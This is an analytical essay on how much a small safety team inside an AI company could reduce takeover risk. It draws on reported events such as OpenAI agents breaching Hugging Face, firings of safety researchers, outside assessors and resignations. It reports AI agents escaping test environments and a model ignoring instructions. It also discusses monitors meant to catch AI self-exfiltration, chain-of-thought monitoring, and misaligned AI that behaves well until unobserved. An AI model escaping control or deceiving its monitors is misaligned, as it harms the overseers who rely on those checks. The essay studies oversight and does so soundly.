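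The attorney general called the attack the predictable result of a culture that put growth and speed before safety. These are allegations in a lawsuit, and OpenAI may have good answers to them. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the company had already called the breach a "warning shot" and promised stronger controls on agents and more isolated environments for testing them.

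If the two employees described their exchange accurately, they may have been asking for no more than the after-the-fact monitoring that even Shah considered workable. Even a daily review might have caught an attack that lasted more than two days. But it isn't clear what kind of monitoring they wanted, so nobody can be sure it would have stopped the agents. Either way, the request conflicted with a release date, as the imaginary team's two-week test did.

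### The pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

After the breach, OpenAI accepted delays that it had apparently been unwilling to risk before. In August it reported a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its models for release (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). In September, after more incidents, it paused the training of its most advanced models while it reviewed what had happened.

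OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an updated version of its most capable model. According to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, the company considered the model unreliable and found that it often ignored instructions.

OpenAI appears to have become much more willing to accept delay after July 2026. Before then, according to the two employees, it would not put a launch at risk to monitor its models more closely. It later stopped training them with no fixed date for restarting. A developer that does not share its safety staff's concern might change in the same way after a bad enough accident.

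Safety staff may have won the argument over GPT-6.1 Astra, and someone had to build and run the tests that exposed the problem. But customers would also dislike a model that ignored their instructions, so leaders with no interest in takeover risk might have made the same choice. The decision must also have been easier because OpenAI had another model to sell. That week it launched GPT-6.1 Sol, an update of a different model, at a fifth of Astra's price.

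Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, reported that by the end of October twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives had asked OpenAI to keep the pause in place until independent oversight existed. They also asked the company to protect whistleblowers.

### The dismissal of three researchers

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. OpenAI told CBS News that they had handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" and broken the trust their work required (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

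The three had been pressing OpenAI on several matters, including the ability to monitor its models' reasoning. Many recent AI models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer. Researchers can read this "chain of thought" to catch a model planning something it shouldn't. A company could design a model to do more of its reasoning internally, which might make it more capable but would make it harder to monitor.

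*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation carried by Hindustan Times, describes how the dispute developed. In the summer of 2026, Greenblatt, then still at Redwood, drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs. One of the three posted it in an OpenAI chat channel that included the chief scientist. By August he and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal, and he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He says that OpenAI authorized him to speak to Greenblatt about it and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

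The second researcher was the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had agreed to let METR investigate the Hugging Face breach, and METR hired Greenblatt to help read the records of what the agents did. The researcher says he raised concerns inside the company that METR wouldn't see enough. A vice-president wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry.

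The third managed safety programs and had signed a petition asking the US government to slow AI development. The three later sent OpenAI's oversight bodies a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, which says 394 of the company's employees signed the petition.

On 1 September, The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but made less of its thinking visible. OpenAI began investigating the leak. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of the three had set their chats with Greenblatt on the messaging app Signal to disappear. A week later the company dismissed all three. One of them says investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies leaking anything, and the three deny ever giving confidential information to anyone outside the company.

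The following account of what OpenAI told them comes from their letter and from posts quoted in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) and *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

| Role | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Contact for METR | The way he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job |
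| Working with other companies to keep AI reasoning readable | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details |
| Safety program manager | She accessed an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and quickly reported opening a sensitive message by mistake |

OpenAI denies that it fired three safety researchers for speaking out. In a statement of 9 October, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it said that its investigation had found a serious breach "beyond what's outlined in the letter" and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman later said that the company had no problem with the email access itself, and that using Signal broke the rules but wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.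 One of the three believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI hasn't said publicly what information the three allegedly mishandled, who received it or whether it did any harm. They may have committed a breach serious enough to get anyone fired. They may have broken a rule that managers normally overlooked, and been fired because they had become inconvenient. Or they may have done nothing wrong. The public evidence fits all of these possibilities. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* acknowledges that OpenAI could have legal and ethical reasons for keeping the details private.

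Mowshowitz also says that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers because of OpenAI's record. In April 2024 the company had dismissed another safety-minded researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports his claim that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and that the company really dismissed him for taking security concerns to the board. Both dismissals are disputed, and Aschenbrenner's unproven account does not prove that the other researchers' account is true.

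One assumption behind the case for a small team is that dismissing it would be more trouble than keeping it. Whatever its reason, OpenAI dismissed three well-known researchers while the press and several governments were already watching, and this caused the company plenty of trouble. Fear of bad publicity evidently didn't protect the researchers. A team that worked quietly on safeguards might be safer from dismissal, since it would give the company's leaders less reason to want it gone.

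The other assumption is that people outside the company can prepare research for the ten to use. That requires the two groups to talk, and two of the three researchers say those conversations are what OpenAI held against them. All three asked the company to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations. A small team elsewhere would be wise to get such rules in writing before it needs them, and to keep to approved channels even when they are slow.

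The researchers also say that their former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outsiders. The researchers have an interest in saying this, but at least some of those colleagues have probably become more careful.

### The outside assessors

OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, including its request for outside safety assessors to have a place inside the company. On 16 November it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They will examine, among other things, whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the assessment, the assessors can see unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the staff responsible.

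This is much better than what the METR contact had worried about in the summer, but less than Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September, when he said he would match Anthropic's offer of employee-like access. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* argues that the company appears to be retreating from that promise, because its announcement cites the White House accord but not Altman's pledge. Under its own offer, Anthropic tells its staff to share information with METR but excludes the design of its models, which it considers especially likely to leak.

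People disagree about why OpenAI signed. According to ITPro, political pressure forced it to, while Mowshowitz writes that nobody was forcing it to do anything. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed the same day, can't explain the agreements, because the company had said five weeks earlier that it was finalizing contracts with assessors. The accord is a more likely influence.

### What changed the leaders' minds

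Safety staff had asked for several of these changes before OpenAI made them, but in most cases a more public event came between the request and the change. The table's last column is a judgement based on the order of events, because nobody has published a record of the leaders' discussions.

| Change at OpenAI | What came before | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Creating the Superalignment team, July 2023 | A co-founder took up the problem | People inside the company |
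| Moving production engineers to security, August 2026 | Years of staff warnings, then the July breach | The breach |
| Letting METR investigate | The breach, and a public call for an inquiry | The breach and outsiders, with staff influencing the details |
| Pausing training, August and September | The breach and later incidents | The incidents |
| Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra's release, September | Poor test results during intense public scrutiny | The test results, and perhaps the scrutiny |
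| Admitting four assessors, November | Altman's pledge, the accord and the researchers' letter | Public and political pressure, with support from staff |

Regulators don't appear in the last column because the clearest legal action came too late. Customers don't appear either, though a wish to keep them may have influenced the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra.

Safety staff can matter even when it takes an accident to persuade company leaders, because the staff may already know how to respond. OpenAI could agree to an outside investigation fairly quickly partly because it had people who knew the outsiders and could explain the systems to them.

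Shlegeris's ten people could prepare in the same way, by testing a monitor in advance so that it is ready to install the day after an accident. Because leaders would accept the monitor only after an accident, it couldn't prevent the first one. The plan therefore depends on that accident being small enough to recover from, as Hugging Face's breach was.

Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, is more optimistic about pressure from staff. He considers the record of people holding AI companies to account "pretty remarkable for the modest amount of effort" behind it. He thinks this is partly because many employees want to do the right thing, and partly because companies fear their staff will come to see them as the villains, which would make it harder to hire and keep talented people.

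Wiblin counts journalists, outside experts and campaigners along with the staff, so the record he describes doesn't show what employees can achieve alone. His explanation also suggests that the number of employees who object matters. When 394 people at one company sign a petition to slow AI development, its leaders have to worry about losing a good part of their workforce. Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, endorsed a slower pace in September, though only after a resignation at Anthropic drew wide attention to the idea. Ten people at a company whose other employees don't share their concern can't threaten a comparable loss.

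### xAI and Meta

When these disputes happened, OpenAI had hundreds of employees who wanted slower progress and leaders who at least claimed to be worried. xAI, which Elon Musk founded, may be a better guide to Shlegeris's scenario. In February 2025, xAI published a draft policy on managing risk and said it would update the policy within three months. It had not done this by July, when it released Grok 4, which was plausibly among the best models in the world. Critics said xAI had also released Grok 4 without testing it for dangerous capabilities.

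Musk said at the launch that AI would most likely be good for humanity, and that even if it wasn't, he would like to be alive to see it. This is close to the attitude of an unconcerned developer. But one objection to the criticism of xAI's policy was that other companies' policies were fairly powerless too, and that one could learn more about a company from its lobbying on regulation.

It is harder to tell whether Meta shares the safety staff's concern. Senior people there joined staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in writing a 2025 paper that urged companies to keep AI reasoning readable. Meta has also signed the White House accord. Neither step commits Meta to accepting a delay, so a company without that concern could have taken both.

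This evidence covers the companies' policies and public positions. It doesn't show what happens when a safety researcher at xAI or Meta asks for two more weeks of testing, which is what someone considering a job there would most want to know.

### The disputes nobody hears about

Disputes usually become public because someone loses badly enough to leave, leak or sue. The public rarely hears about a researcher who asks for a better monitor and gets it, or one who is refused and goes back to work.

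Suppose safety staff win 60 of every 100 disputes, and that outsiders hear about one win in 20 but one loss in four. Outsiders would know of three wins and ten losses, even though the staff usually won. If the company's publicity department decided what got out, wins could be overrepresented instead. Outsiders who heard about one win in four and one loss in 20 would know of 15 wins and two losses.

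Both kinds of distortion probably affect the record at OpenAI, where some facts come from anonymous former employees and others from company statements. The cases can still show that a company that claims to care about safety may leave its staff short of compute or turn down a request for closer monitoring, but counting them would give a misleading estimate of how often this happens.

Prevented accidents can also go unnoticed. If closer monitoring had caught OpenAI's agents on their first night, Hugging Face might never have known that it was in danger, and the two employees would have had no warning to tell a newspaper about. Even when agents did escape, AI companies often disclosed it weeks or months afterwards, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found out, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

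Counting public disputes over safety is also a misleading way to compare AI companies, because the least concerned company might have the fewest. A company with no safety staff has no disputes with them, and it can't break a safety policy it never published. xAI and Meta could therefore produce fewer embarrassing stories than OpenAI while taking less care.

The assessors now entering OpenAI could reveal some of the quiet disputes, since they can talk to staff who haven't resigned or gone to the press. But Apollo's agreement lets it publish information from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say that it refused.

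## How much risk a small team might remove

In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris claims that ten thoughtful people could "substantially reduce" the risk from a careless company, but he doesn't say by how much. Other researchers have published numerical estimates of takeover risk in different kinds of future. These don't isolate a safety team's effect, but they help show what estimating that effect would require.

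### Published estimates of takeover risk

Greenblatt's estimates of takeover risk, from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E, are his own judgements. No AI has ever taken control from humans, so he had no past cases to base them on.

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the policy scenario AI 2040 with Greenblatt, gave a larger set of estimates in a supplement comparing the options open to the United States. Hamamoto summarizes the supplement. The table uses AI 2040's plan letters, and "takeoff" means the time between AI that can automate coding and AI that could take over.

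| AI 2040 plan | What happens | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Countries agree to a slowdown and verify it | About 6 years | 72% |
| B | The US sabotages China's AI program and spends the extra lead on safety | About 2 to 3 years | 50% |
| C+ | The US buys time through domestic regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% |
| C | The leading company spends some of its lead on safety | About 1.1 years | 40% |
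| D | Companies race at nearly full speed | About 1 year | 25% |

These are Lifland's medians across different ways of carrying out each plan from early 2029. He is "very much not confident" in the exact values, but he is confident that AI 2040's Plan A is much better than its Plans B to D.

Estimates for AI 2040's Plan D vary widely. Greenblatt gives a 55% chance of avoiding takeover, while his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo gives 10%. Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind the scenario. In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he also gave a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even if the world adopts AI 2040's Plan A. One reader who replied to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement put the chance of extinction or permanent loss of control at 98% if the leading companies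 carry on as they are.

An effect of one percentage point, or even ten, is small compared with disagreements like these. But people who disagree about the total risk may still agree about how much a change would help. In AI 2040's Plan C, Kokotajlo puts takeover risk at roughly 70% and Greenblatt at about 20%. Their estimates for Plan D are about 20 and 25 points higher, respectively. This comparison is rough, because the Plan C figures describe one particular story and the Plan D figures cover a wider range of cases. Still, a safety team's value is also a difference between two risks, so people may be able to estimate it without agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

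### Why the gap between two plans is not the effect of a team

Greenblatt's risk estimates for Plans A and E are 68 points apart, but hiring safety staff could not close much of that gap, because the plans also differ in other ways. Similarly, schools with a librarian may get better exam results partly because they have more money and smaller classes, and a poor school that hired a librarian would still have large classes.

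Greenblatt's plans differ in political will, lead time and leadership as well as in how many people work on safety, and this is true even of Plans D and E. Leaders who tolerate a small safety team may also be slightly more careful about other things, so even without the team, their company might be safer than a Plan E company.

By Hamamoto's figures, AI 2040's Plan A includes a million years of safety researchers' work, compared with 200 under its Plan D, and computing power for safety equivalent to running 100 billion H100s (a common AI chip) for a year, compared with 500,000. Plan A has 5,000 times the labour and 200,000 times the compute, and its takeoff is about six times as long. Lifland judges that these differences together reduce the risk by 47 percentage points. Ten people working through a one-year takeoff would supply only a twentieth of the labour that Plan D assumes.

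AI 2040's Plan D requires companies to spend at least 1% of their resources on safety, and anything less counts as a Plan E. If resources are measured by compute, Shlegeris's company would meet that threshold with the 3% that Greenblatt expects the team to get, but not with Shah's 0.3%. Greenblatt puts the risk at 75% for Plan E and 45% for AI 2040's Plan D, but the 30-point difference doesn't measure how much risk a team removes by getting its budget up to 1%. The two estimates were made in different years and use different definitions, and the difference also includes the effects of everything else that separates the two scenarios.

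It is better to multiply the gap between plans by the team's effect on which plan is chosen. Suppose the ten found evidence of danger that raised the chance of the United States choosing AI 2040's Plan A over its Plan D by one percentage point. With Lifland's 47-point gap, that would reduce takeover risk by 0.47 points. The one-point figure is invented, and it is generous because five of the scenario's authors put the total chance of Plan A at only 3% to 15%, and 80,000 Hours gives 5% to 20% for that plan or something like it. If the team raised the chance by only a tenth of a point, the reduction would be about 0.05 points.

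### Multiplying four chances

A separate calculation can estimate how much risk the team removes with its own safeguards. Suppose the ten build a monitor to catch an AI trying to copy itself out of the company. Four things must be true for the monitor to prevent a catastrophe. Every percentage in this table is invented.

| What must be true | Chance | Futures left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous failure arises at this company | 20% | 200 |
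| The monitor would stop it if it were running | 25% | 50 |
| The monitor is running at the time | 40% | 20 |
| No other developer causes the same catastrophe | 50% | 10 |

The team prevents a catastrophe in ten futures out of 1,000, lowering the risk by one percentage point (0.20 × 0.25 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.01). If the chance that the monitor is running were 10% instead of 40%, the team would lower the risk by only 0.25 points.

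Either way, the team makes no difference to the outcome in at least 99% of futures. The work can still be worth doing. As one reply to Shlegeris noted, alignment plans vary so much in usefulness that the best one may help in only a minority of possible futures.

A single row can depend on many requirements. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* lists eight conditions behind Google's safety plan of April 2025, and argues that the plan fails if any one of them does. If eight independent conditions each had a 90% chance of holding (an invented number), the chance that all eight held would be 43%.

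The ten could guard against the loss or failure of one safeguard by building several that depend on different things. One monitor has a 40% chance of running and a 25% chance of working if it runs, so the chance of both is 10%. If three equally good safeguards succeeded or failed independently, the chance that at least one would both run and work would be 27%, and the benefit would rise from 1 point to 2.7. If the leaders kept all three or removed all three, the benefit would be about 2.3 points. If it were also true that any trick an AI used to get past one safeguard would get past the others, the extra two would add nothing.

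The chance that nobody else causes the catastrophe depends heavily on how many other careless companies there are. If there are four, and each has an independent 16% chance of causing it (another invented number), there is about a 50% chance that none of them does. If there are nine, that chance falls to about 21%, and the team's benefit shrinks to about 0.4 points. The team's safeguards are therefore worth more at a company with a clear lead than at one of many equals.

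Someone who thinks catastrophe is 98% likely on the present course would probably expect other developers to cause it even if this company didn't. If there were only a 2% chance that no one else would cause it, the monitor would remove only 0.04 percentage points of risk. Extreme pessimism about AI is therefore a poor reason to build safeguards at one company, though it might be a good reason to look for evidence that could change government policy.

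The same company can also cause the catastrophe later. If the monitor stops one model from escaping, an unconcerned developer may repair the fault and train a more dangerous model. A 50% chance that this ends in catastrophe anyway would halve the team's benefit. Kokotajlo would probably choose a higher number, since he doubts that anyone can build an aligned superintelligence while moving as fast as possible. He expects that developers will need to stop several times on the way, and perhaps restart some training from scratch, which the ten can't make their company do.

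### Subtracting the costs

A team can also add risk by falsely reassuring people outside the company or by speeding up AI development. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that reassurance adds 0.2 percentage points of risk and acceleration adds 0.1. With the original values, the team would still reduce risk by 0.7 points overall. If the monitor had only a 10% chance of running, the team would increase risk by 0.05 points overall.

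The team breaks even when the product of the four chances equals its total downsides. If those downsides are 0.3 points, the team breaks even when the monitor has a 12% chance of running and the other three chances stay the same. The next table gives the break-even value for each chance and shows the results for a range of values, again changing only one chance at a time. The ranges are illustrative guesses.

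| Chance | Original value | Break-even value | Range tried | Benefit before costs, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dangerous failure arises here | 20% | 6% | 10% to 40% | 0.5 to 2.0 |
| The monitor would stop it | 25% | 7.5% | 5% to 50% | 0.2 to 2.0 |
| The monitor is running | 40% | 12% | 5% to 80% | 0.1 to 2.0 |
| Nobody else causes it | 50% | 15% | 25% to 75% | 0.5 to 1.5 |

Because the chances are multiplied together, halving any of them halves the benefit. The most important chance is therefore the one whose estimate could be wrong by the largest factor. In this table, that is the chance that the monitor is running, which varies sixteenfold. A wide range seems reasonable, given how much more willing OpenAI became to accept delay after the Hugging Face breach.

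The ten also have the most influence over this chance, because they can choose safeguards that their colleagues will tolerate. They have little control over how many other companies are careless.

The estimate of how much risk the team adds could also be wrong by a large factor. If the team added one full point, it would remove no risk on balance with the original values. Some of the added risk would also remain after the benefits had gone. If leaders switch the monitor off, it can't stop anything, but the company can still tell legislators about its safety team. The risk from acceleration might fall, since nobody would be relying on the monitor to give the AI more freedom, but the risk from reassurance would not.

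### What evidence could narrow the numbers

The easiest estimate to improve is the chance that a safeguard is running, because checking it requires no forecast about superintelligence. A safety team could keep a dated list of the safeguards it proposed, those the company installed and those later removed. If a team proposed 20 safeguards and eight were running at the next launch, the best estimate would be 40%, but with so few cases the underlying rate could easily be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. Records from several companies would help, especially those whose leaders don't care much about safety.

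Researchers can test whether a monitor would stop a dangerous AI by telling a model to get past it and counting how often the model succeeds. Such tests could show whether a company meets Shlegeris's 5% limit on escapes by a model that is trying to get out. Whether the company meets his 1% limit on escapes overall also depends on how likely a model is to try without being told to, which is much harder to find out.

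Tests of today's models may also be poor evidence about later ones. Kokotajlo worries most about hidden failures, in which a misaligned AI understands its situation and behaves well until it no longer needs to. A monitor that catches 90% of a current model's attempts to misbehave might catch a much smaller share of a smarter model's.

Reports of accidents and near misses are evidence of how likely a dangerous failure is at the company. Agents leaving their test environment every month would suggest a higher risk than if it happened once in three years. But a company that barely monitors its AI will notice few accidents, so a short list may be a bad sign. Estimating the chance of a catastrophe from the number of small accidents also takes judgement.

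Outside assessors who examined several companies could say whether other developers were likely to make the same mistake. Estimating the harm a safety team might do would require different evidence, such as how legislators react to learning that a company has one, or whether the company brought a launch forward after installing a safeguard. Each study would make one estimate more precise, but someone would still have to decide how to combine the estimates.

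### When the numbers depend on one another

Using an average for each chance can give the wrong answer even if every average is correct. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. The numbers for each case are invented so that their averages match the original four chances.

| | Alignment is hard | Alignment is easy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dangerous failure arises here | 36% | 4% | 20% |
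| The monitor would stop it | 10% | 40% | 25% |
| The monitor is running | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Nobody else causes it | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Risk removed, in percentage points | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

The true benefit is 0.4 percentage points. Multiplying the four averages gives one point, which is too high because most dangerous failures happen in the hard world, where the monitor is least likely to work and other developers are most likely to fail too.

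A company's attitude can create a similar problem. Suppose half of all companies are reckless, with a 30% chance of a dangerous failure and a 20% chance that the monitor is running. For the rest, the chances are 10% and 60%. The averages are still 20% and 40%, but if the other two chances are unchanged, the average benefit is 0.75 percentage points. An estimate based on the averages for all companies would overstate the team's usefulness at the kind of company Shlegeris has in mind.

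Dependence can also help the team. If dangerous companies usually have a small accident first, and the accident persuades their leaders to install the monitor, the monitor will tend to be running where it is most needed. Swapping the 20% and 60% in the last example raises the benefit to 1.25 points. OpenAI's change of attitude suggests that this is possible, but a company's first serious accident might be a catastrophe, and installing the monitor afterwards would be too late.

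The safest method is to do the calculation separately for each kind of world and then average the results. This requires more guesses, but it shows contradictions between them, such as assuming both that alignment is very hard and that a cheap monitor would usually work.

### The average employee and the last one hired

If a team of 30 removes one percentage point of risk, each member removes one thirtieth of a point on average, or has about a one in 3,000 chance of making the difference. Someone deciding whether to become the thirtieth member needs to know how much more a team of 30 would achieve than a team of 29, rather than the average.

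If returns diminish, that number is below the average. Suppose the first ten people remove 0.8 points, the next ten remove 0.15 and the last ten remove 0.05. Each of the last ten then removes about 0.005 points, roughly a seventh of the average.

The last person to join can also matter far more than the average member. If the monitor needs someone watching it at all hours, and 30 people can just manage this but 29 can't, the thirtieth person adds the full percentage point of risk reduction. So does each of the others, because the monitor would fail if any one of them left. Adding up these individual effects would give 30 points, though the team removes only one.

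The harm a safety team might do doesn't rise evenly with headcount either. A company can probably advertise a team of ten almost as well as a team of 30, so the first few recruits may cause most of the false reassurance. Later recruits would then add less benefit but also less harm. The risk of acceleration depends more on what each person works on. A thirtieth member who made the company's product more useful could do harm even if the team as a whole did good.

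The effect of taking a job also depends on who would get it otherwise. If a recruit could remove 0.005 points of risk, but the company would otherwise have hired somebody 80% as effective, the recruit removes only 0.001 points more than that person would have. If the job would otherwise have stayed empty, the recruit's effect is the full 0.005 points.

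## What public resignations have changed

When a safety researcher leaves an AI company, the company loses that person's work, which may be easy to replace. Several people have tried to achieve more by publicly explaining why they left. The economist Albert Hirschman called leaving an organisation "exit" and trying to change it from within "voice". A public resignation combines the two, since people listen to the complaint partly because the person has quit.

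A resignation has an effect only if something happens that would otherwise have happened later or not at all. A company that announces a new safeguard a week after a researcher quits may have been planning it for months.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

The easiest effect to trace came in 2024, when several people who worried about catastrophic risk left OpenAI. Two key members of its Superalignment team said the company put financial gain ahead of reducing the dangers of AI much smarter than people, according to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026). William Saunders told a US Senate committee that he resigned because he had "lost faith" that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about AGI on its own. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left in April, had lost confidence in the company for much the same reason.

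OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, a stake in the company that vested, or became theirs, after they had worked there long enough. It asked departing employees to sign an agreement that included a non-disparagement clause, a promise never to criticize the company, and that barred them from revealing the clause existed. Anyone who refused risked losing vested equity. Kokotajlo refused, although his equity made up most of his family's wealth.

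The news site Vox revealed the agreements on 17 May 2024. Altman said the next day that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the threat to vested equity, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents that contained the threat and had his signature on them. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI had removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and promised not to cancel anyone's vested equity. It also released former employees from the clause, unless the clause also bound the company.

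The cause is fairly clear in this case. OpenAI had used these agreements for years, it dropped them within days of the first report, and nothing else that week gave it a reason to. But resignations alone hadn't been enough, since other people had left earlier, signed and kept quiet. The change required someone who would rather lose the money than sign, a journalist who obtained the documents, and current employees who were angry to learn what they would face if they left.

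OpenAI also didn't have to delay a model or give up any compute to drop the clause, and keeping it would have made hiring harder. A developer that didn't share the safety staff's concern might have made the same decision.

Ending the agreements let more people describe what they had seen, though it didn't make any AI system safer. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter asking AI companies not to forbid criticism about risk and to support "a culture of open criticism", as The Hill reported. They still worried about confidentiality agreements, which protect a company's secrets and which OpenAI had kept. They complained that these agreements let them raise concerns only with "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling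 for whistle-blower protections* adds that they wanted protection from retaliation. Six of the 13 stayed anonymous.

In 2025 California passed a law that protects employees of leading AI companies who report catastrophic risks. The people who left OpenAI had helped make the case for such protection, but so had many others.

### Kokotajlo's work after leaving

Kokotajlo probably has more public influence now than he did as an employee. In April 2025 his AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about AI systems that automate AI research and soon become far more capable than people. In one of its two endings, the AI systems kill nearly everyone. J. D. Vance, the US vice-president, said the next month that he had read it. In July 2026 Kokotajlo and his colleagues followed *AI 2027* with *AI 2040*.

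He could hardly have published such work while at OpenAI, since it described how a fictional company much like OpenAI loses control of its AI. Leaving also made him more credible, because someone who has risked most of his savings for the right to criticize a company is unlikely to be criticizing it for money.

The effect of Kokotajlo's work is harder to identify. No government has adopted AI 2040's Plan A, and a vice-president can read a scenario without acting on it. His case is also unusual because he already had a record as a forecaster, founded an organisation and kept publishing for years. His success is a poor guide to what others could achieve by resigning, because the many who left and had little influence are much harder to name.

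### Two resignations in February 2026

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, left on the day the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, according to *AI researchers resign from Anthropic and OpenAI citing safety concerns*. She explained her decision in an essay in The New York Times. Her main worry was that advertising would give OpenAI a reason to exploit what people tell a chatbot in confidence, which is a different problem from takeover risk. The tests had already started when the essay appeared, so it could at most have influenced how OpenAI continued them.

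Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic on 9 February and planned to study poetry. He had led its Safeguards Research Team since the company formed it in early 2025, and had worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and on chatbots' tendency to flatter their users. He told his colleagues that "the world is in peril" from several connected crises, including AI and biological weapons. He also wrote that people at Anthropic constantly faced pressure "to set aside what matters most".

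Landymore, in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, called Sharma's resignation letter "painfully devoid of specifics". Sharma named no decision he thought was wrong and no change that would have kept him at the company. Confidentiality may have limited what he could write, but Anthropic had nothing specific to answer or correct. Neither Landymore nor Semafor reported a reply from the company.

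Fifteen days after Sharma resigned, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training if its safety measures fell behind. His resignation didn't prevent the change, whether or not he knew it was planned.

Landymore contrasts these public exits with that of Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher who left OpenAI quietly. Before leaving, Cunningham sent his colleagues a message accusing the company of turning his team into a propaganda arm and discouraging research critical of AI's effects. His complaint was more specific than Sharma's, but he first sent it to people inside the company. Colleagues who can act on a complaint may find a specific one more useful, though a vague one spreads more widely because it reveals nothing confidential.

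### Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon's resignation attracted by far the most attention, although he wasn't on a safety team. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he was leaving because neither company was acting responsibly.

He thought OpenAI's staff hadn't fully understood what was at stake for civilization. He thought Anthropic's staff did understand, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. He considered the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure around it, but did not claim it was fake, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling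 with our lives*.

He had less direct evidence of misconduct than his post might suggest. He had been at Anthropic for only four months and told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he hadn't seen it compromise safety to stay ahead. He feared it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He also thought excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China sometimes helped justify continuing.

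Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested. This made his warning more believable, since he no longer stood to gain from exaggerating how powerful the company's AI was. He still owned OpenAI equity, so in theory he could benefit if Anthropic did badly, but he had criticized both companies.

Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that neither company immediately answered the Associated Press's questions. The most important replies came from two people who still worked at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads a team that studies how to oversee AI, said he was speaking for himself. He wrote that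 senior employees were generally the most worried, and that researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only methods that could "nudge" them towards better behaviour.

Without these replies from staff who had stayed, confirming that the fear was real, a sceptic could have dismissed Coxon as a new junior employee. Hubinger and Marks had much more authority, but they had held senior safety jobs for some time without attracting nearly as large an audience until the resignation gave people a reason to listen.

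The post had more than 170 million views within about a week, according to Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate*. Coxon appeared on CNN, CBS and Fox News, politicians and celebrities mentioned him, and the podcaster Joe Rogan interviewed Kokotajlo. A view means only that the post appeared on someone's screen, but the interviews show that the subject reached people who didn't normally follow AI.

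The law changed much less. The House of Representatives had just begun a seven-week recess, and Understanding AI thought it unlikely that any AI legislation would pass before the new year. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) mentioned efforts to suspend AI progress until federal oversight existed, but the article appeared within a day of the post, so those efforts had presumably begun earlier. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reports that Coxon acknowledged his departure wouldn't slow the race. He hoped to add another insider's voice to the warnings.

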